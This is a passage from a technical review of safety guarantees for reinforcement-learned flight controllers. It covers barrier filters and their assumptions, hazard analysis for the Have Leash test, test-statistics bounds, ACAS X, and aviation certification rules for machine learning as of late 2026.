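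They tested four policies on 40 simulated flights each. The trained policy always took its highest-rated action, two others chose at random 10% or 30% of the time, and the last always chose at random. None violated any limit, and the largest pitch angle was about 19 degrees. However, 40 flights without a violation can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as about 7% for each policy. Training did improve performance. The trained policy averaged a return of −1,873 with 27 gain changes per flight, compared with −2,353 and 987 for the random policy.

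The proof has a gap, because it treats each gain setting separately. For a setting $k$, it shows that the tracking error $z$ stays within a region

$$z^{\top}P(k)\,z\le\rho$$

whose shape depends on $k$, while the policy switches between settings. Suppose the error has two components. Controller A never lets $x^2+4y^2$ increase, and controller B never lets $4x^2+y^2$ increase. If B takes over at $x=2$, $y=0$, its quantity is 16, which permits $y$ to reach 4. If A takes over there, its quantity is 64, which permits $x$ to reach 8. Each controller is stable alone, but badly timed switches between them could quadruple the error.

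A designer could close the gap by finding one matrix $P$ that works for every setting, or by proving that the policy holds each setting long enough for the error to shrink. Tsai and colleagues mention a minimum holding time but don't derive its length. The random policy changed its gains 987 times in 1,000 steps, so it can't have held each setting for several steps. The training reward also still includes a large penalty for leaving the permitted range, which would be unnecessary if every available action were safe.

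Even if completed, the guarantee would not ensure collision avoidance on its own. The safe set only limits how far the drone strays from a planned path, so something else has to plan a path with enough clearance from obstacles. The theorem allows for sharp changes in that path but has no term for wind. The tests show that the learned gain choices beat random ones, but not that they beat a well-tuned conventional controller, because they don't include a controller with fixed gains, the usual setup in flight.

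## What must hold in flight, and what aviation regulators accept

Every guarantee described so far has the form "if these assumptions hold, the aircraft stays safe". With a correctly programmed filter, a collision therefore requires at least one broken assumption, so

$$\mathbb P[\text{collision}]\ \le\ \sum_i\ \mathbb P[\text{assumption } i \text{ fails during the flight}]$$

The proofs commonly rely on five assumptions: the drone knows its own state, it detects every obstacle in time, the wind stays within a limit, the delays are known, and other aircraft behave as the model predicts. If each holds on 99.9% of flights, at least one may fail on up to 0.5% of flights. The proofs don't cover those flights, so they guarantee only that collisions occur on at most one flight in 200. The true rate may be much lower, since a broken assumption often does no harm.

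### Position, obstacles, wind and delay

A filter works from an estimate of the drone's position. If it keeps the estimated position 50 cm from a wall and the estimate is off by 60 cm, the drone can hit the wall even though every inequality in the filter holds. Errors in speed matter too. A drone that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 3.52 m to stop from 7.5 m/s, but a filter that receives a speed of 7 m/s will leave only 3.06 m.

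Position errors caused some of the Delft racer's crashes, and many filter experiments avoided such errors by tracking the drone with motion capture. The usual remedy is a wider margin. To cover both errors in this example, the drone has to start braking about a metre earlier and needs an extra 1.2 m between two obstacles before it may enter the gap. No margin is wide enough if the estimator loses track of the position altogether, so the drone must also be able to detect this and land.

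The distance at which a drone detects an obstacle limits its safe speed. With the same brakes and a delay of 0.1 seconds, a drone that detects a thin branch at 3 m can stop in time from at most 6.2 m/s. If poor light halves the detection distance, the limit falls to 4.2 m/s. A designer can restore the guarantee for stationary obstacles by capping the speed, but the drone must then fly more slowly everywhere it might meet a branch. A speed cap doesn't help against obstacles that approach from outside the camera's view, which were the main cause of the Zhejiang drone's failures among moving obstacles. Detecting those takes more cameras, which add weight and computation.

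The designer has to choose how much wind the proof allows for. A larger allowance lengthens the stopping distance, and with an allowance of 8 m/s², equal to the drone's maximum braking, no distance would be enough to guarantee a stop. A smaller allowance lets the drone fly faster but leaves more gusts outside the proof. In fan tests by AL-Sunni and colleagues, wind that the fixed filter did not account for pushed a Crazyflie across its safety boundary. Their adaptive filter needs a smaller allowance because it estimates the wind in flight, but the estimate always lags behind a sudden gust.

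Delay is most troublesome when it varies. Suppose a command usually takes effect after 40 milliseconds but occasionally takes 120 because the processor is busy. At 7.5 m/s, the extra 80 milliseconds add 60 cm to the stopping distance. The designer can set the filter for the longest delay, but then the drone leaves an extra 60 cm at every obstacle to allow for a rare event. The designer also has to measure the delay on the real aircraft, since Kaufmann and colleagues found it was three times as long as in simulation.

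### Other aircraft

If another drone can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction, it may be up to 4 m from its predicted position after one second and 16 m after two. A filter can assume that the other drone will hold its course, which leaves plenty of room to manoeuvre, but the guarantee then ends when the other drone turns. Allowing for every possible turn keeps the guarantee valid, but in dense traffic the regions the filter has to avoid soon overlap and leave no way through.

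Taye, Valenti and colleagues, in *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility*, test a compromise in simulations of up to 32 aircraft within a radius of 15 km. The aircraft fly at 25 to 70 m/s and don't communicate. Each plans its own route with a Markov decision process whose model is known, so nothing is learned by trial and error. To predict a neighbour's movements, it simulates a few possible flights and estimates how quickly flights that start close together can separate:

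$$\text{distance after } t \text{ seconds}\ \le\ (\text{initial distance})\times K e^{kt}$$

If $K=1$ and $k=0.1$, for example, an initial uncertainty of 10 m grows to 27 m after ten seconds. The planner subtracts reward for entering the resulting region. The team then tried two additions, a shield that blocks dangerous actions and an extra shaping term in the reward.

At best, the shield reduced near mid-air collisions by 78.71% compared with the basic planner, and the reward-shaping term reduced them by 85.14%. This comparison suggests that a shield is not always the more effective tool. Neither method eliminated near mid-air collisions, even though the simulation had perfect sensing and no wind.

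The prediction's guarantee is only probabilistic. It covers most flights of the kind that the planner simulated, so a neighbour that flies differently may leave the predicted region. Position errors make this more likely. If the true initial uncertainty were 30 m, the region in the example should extend to 82 m after ten seconds instead of 27 m. A larger region would restore the protection, but it would also mean longer detours and fewer aircraft in the same airspace.

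### Deriving the constraints from the hazards

A filter can enforce only the constraints it is given. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) shows how engineers can derive these constraints. It analyses a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network trained with PPO would fly a wingman into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A barrier filter would correct the network's commands, and a safety pilot would be on board. The wingman would be the X-62A VISTA or the Calspan Learjet, both described earlier.

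The analysis starts from five unacceptable outcomes: injury or death, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, entry into prohibited airspace, and mission failure. The team then lists the hazards that could lead to these outcomes and turns each hazard into a constraint.

| Hazard | Constraint | Main protection in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to another aircraft or terrain | Keep the minimum separation | Filter for the lead, altitude limits for terrain, safety pilot for other traffic |
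| Loss of control | Maintain control | Envelope monitor and safety pilot |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | Stay inside it | Filter |
| Manoeuvre too violent for the pilot or airframe | Stay within their limits | Envelope monitor |
| Loss of recorded data | Store data until the crew can offload it | Data recorder |
| Planned operations not carried out | Carry out the plan | Crew and ground station |

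Only two of the six constraints reach the filter, and one of those only in part. For separation from the lead, the formula is

$$\varphi=|p_W-p_L|-d_{\min}\ \ge\ 0$$

where $p_W$ and $p_L$ are the positions of the wingman and the lead, and $d_{\min}$ is the minimum distance. This describes the safe set, not a control-invariant one, so the designers have to find a stricter function that accounts for speed and apply the barrier condition to that.

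The next stage examines every signal between the components. For each one, the team asks what would happen if it were sent when it shouldn't be, not sent when needed, sent too early or too late, or continued for too long or stopped too soon. For example, if the lead's position report might be wrong, both aircraft have to check that its values are plausible. If the report stops arriving, the wingman can estimate the lead's position from earlier reports until the uncertainty grows too large, and must then follow a contingency plan.

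Two more requirements concern timing: the lead must sample all parts of a report at the same moment, and the wingman must tolerate small delays. At 200 m/s, a report a tenth of a second old misplaces the lead by 20 m, which is more than the 50 feet (15 m) the test specifies between the wingman's nose and the lead's tail.

Several assumptions behind the proofs thus become requirements on sensors, radios and crews. The team's list of common causes of hazards includes loss of GPS, sensing or data, and an aircraft that departs from its flight plan. The barrier theorem also depends on the wingman starting far enough from the lead and from the edge of the airspace for the filter to prevent a violation, and the analysis revealed the need to check this before the network takes over.

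If the filter fails, it sends an error signal and control passes to the safety pilot. This is safer than using the unfiltered command.

Some desirable behaviour doesn't suit a strict limit. For example, crossing the lead's jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues treat such cases as soft constraints, which shape the network's training but aren't enforced by the filter. When the aircraft are close, the wingman should stay behind the lead and no higher, so that the safety pilot can see it. Between 100 and 300 feet from the lead, it should close at less than 10 feet per second. It should also stay 50 feet away from the path the lead flew over the past minute. A design with a formal filter therefore still uses reward penalties for these constraints, and the safety pilot judges whether a breach matters.

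The analysis can't catch every mistake in the specification. Hobbs and colleagues measure heading clockwise from north, but their formula for the wingman's target position uses the cosine for the east coordinate and the sine for the north. If the lead flies north and the wingman should be directly behind it, the formula puts the target to the west, off the lead's left wing. The separation filter would still work, because it uses only distance, but the wingman would fly to the wrong place.

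Have Leash was a plan, so the analysis provides no evidence that the filter works. It also leaves the designers to set important numbers, including how often the filter may miss a dangerous command or correct a safe one.

### What flight tests can show

Suppose every flight has the same collision probability $p$ and the flights are independent. The chance of $N$ flights without a collision is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

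$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

With 300 clean flights, the bound is 1%. To lower it to one in a million, the team needs about 3 million clean flights. At five minutes each, these would take one drone more than 28 years of continuous flying. One collision in $N$ flights would raise the bound to about $4.7/N$.

The calculation also applies only to the conditions and software the team tested. Flights on one calm afternoon are weak evidence about flights on a windy one, and if the developers retrain the network, they have to start counting again. Simulation makes a large $N$ practical, but the bound applies only to the simulator, and simulation predicted real crashes poorly for the Delft racer.

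Regulators expect catastrophic failures on large airliners to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. Hobbs and colleagues say autonomous controllers would need hundreds of billions of hours, but the self-driving car study they cite counted miles, not hours.

A monitor can reduce the number of flights, because a collision then requires two things to go wrong:

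$$\mathbb P[\text{collision}]=\mathbb P[\text{rescue needed}]\times\mathbb P[\text{rescue fails}\mid\text{rescue needed}]$$

If the policy needs a rescue on at most one flight in 100, and at most one rescue in 10,000 fails, the chance of a failed rescue on any flight is at most one in a million. About 300 ordinary flights without a rescue would support the first figure, and 30,000 successful rescues would support the second. Engineers can provoke rescues deliberately. The Have Leash plan includes tests in which a scripted controller replaces the network, and others in which a computer simulates the signals of a lead aircraft.

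The saving depends on the policy rarely needing rescue and on provoked rescues being as difficult as real ones. A wrong position estimate could both make the policy steer towards an obstacle and prevent the monitor from detecting the obstacle, so real rescues could fail more often than provoked ones.

### ACAS X: a certified system built from costs

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed a version called ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the successor to TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, a 2012 article by Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, describes the method.

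The system's logic comes from a Markov decision process. In the basic version, the state contains the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the advice now in force. A near mid-air collision, which means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a high cost. Alerting the pilot has a small cost, as does reversing or strengthening earlier advice. A program works backwards to find the expected total cost of each piece of advice $a$ in each state $s$:

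$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The program does this before flight and stores the results in a table. Because the aircraft's sensors are imperfect, the onboard computer estimates the probability of each state, weights the table's costs by those probabilities, and gives the advice with the lowest average cost.

This involves the same trade-off as a reward penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert, the system alerts the pilot only when doing so lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. The designers set the penalties by trial and error. They simulated the system, looked for near collisions and unnecessary alerts, adjusted the penalties and recomputed the table.

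Simulation provided much of the evidence for accepting ACAS X. Its developers used radar recordings to build statistical models of how aircraft meet, generated millions of encounters, and compared the new system's collision risk and alert rate with those of TCAS. Formal verification helped to find weaknesses. In 2015, Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues proved which advice is safe in which states, given assumptions about how quickly the pilot responds and how the other aircraft flies. Some of the advice in a development version of the table conflicted with their proof. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published the joint standard for the airliner version in 2018, and the FAA based its technical standard order, TSO-C219, on it.

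ACAS X therefore shows that regulators can certify a cost-based system without requiring proof that it prevents every collision. But it has advantages that a drone's learned policy lacks. Its states have few enough variables for engineers to examine the whole table, pilots carry out its advice, and air traffic control normally keeps aircraft apart before the system has to act. A large policy network trained on penalties is harder to certify mainly because engineers can't inspect it in the same way.

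Even a neural network can be checked if it is small enough. For ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate an early lookup table, which reduced about two gigabytes of data to a few megabytes. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used the program Reluplex to prove properties of these networks, including that a network never advises "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Such proofs cover particular properties of the network, not the safety of the whole flight, and they become much harder for networks that process camera images.

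### The position of regulators in late 2026

Aviation authorities assign software a development assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The flight controls of an airliner normally require level A. Small drones often don't go through this process. In the United States, for example, Part 107 of the FAA's rules lets operators fly drones under 55 pounds without an airworthiness certificate, but generally requires a person to keep the drone in sight. The rules below matter for larger aircraft and riskier operations.

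SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their presentation on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The network must not change after deployment, and developers can't use the standard if the safety assessment requires a level above C. A later issue will cover reinforcement learning. The committee aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026, but an undated listing on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still shows a draft due at the end of the year. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

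A policy that stops learning before deployment is as fixed as any supervised network, so the ban on learning in service wouldn't exclude it. The training data is more likely to be a problem, because a reinforcement learner generates its own and has no list of correct commands. A developer might try to solve this by training a second network to copy the policy, as researchers did with the ACAS Xu table, but someone would still have to show that the policy's commands were correct.

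The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies systems by how much human involvement they require. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as assisting a person, Level 2 systems as acting under human oversight, and Level 3 systems as operating with little or no human intervention. A learned autopilot would be Level 2 or 3, depending on the pilot's role.

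EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025, which it presents as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 but only supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning will follow. The proposal isn't yet law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

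In June 2026, the agency also released a draft of its third concept paper on artificial intelligence. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present. A concept paper sets out the agency's thinking and has no legal force. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft, reports two relevant proposals. One is an independent "operational oversight system" that would take over a human supervisor's role in some Level 3 operations. The other would let a developer meet an assurance level one step lower if the system made flying safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. If the essay is accurate, the first proposal is close to a trusted monitor over an untrusted controller.

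The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence required and recorded it in an issue paper, the FAA's document for settling new certification questions case by case. The function is at level D because the pilot can ignore the recommendation. Cofer works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant.

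The same process could in principle accept a learned controller with a monitor, but advising on altitude is very different from controlling the aircraft. The first systems that EASA was expected to approve also only inform the crew. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun alerts and traffic detection. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report published in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems for autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

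Adding a monitor doesn't automatically reduce the evidence regulators require for the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned component at level A or B, and that neither authority lowers the requirements just because the network is part of a larger system. If that policy also applies to a network behind an independent monitor, it removes much of the benefit of the Simplex design, which is meant to spare engineers from verifying the complex controller. But the paper also lists runtime monitors among the methods being studied for showing compliance, so the question remains open.

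ASTM F3269 fits this design much better. ASTM International, another standards body, first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021. It describes how to limit a "complex function", which is one that developers can't verify by conventional methods and could be a learned policy. A safety monitor tracks the aircraft, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function before the aircraft leaves its permitted limits. The developer has to assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level the aircraft's safety requires.

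F3269 therefore provides for a learned flight controller behind a trusted monitor, but it is an industry practice, so the authority still has to accept it for a particular aircraft and operation. The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard won't cover such a controller if it was trained by reinforcement learning, and EASA's proposed specifications don't either. As of October 2026, a developer who wants to certify one has to negotiate the required evidence with the authority case by case.
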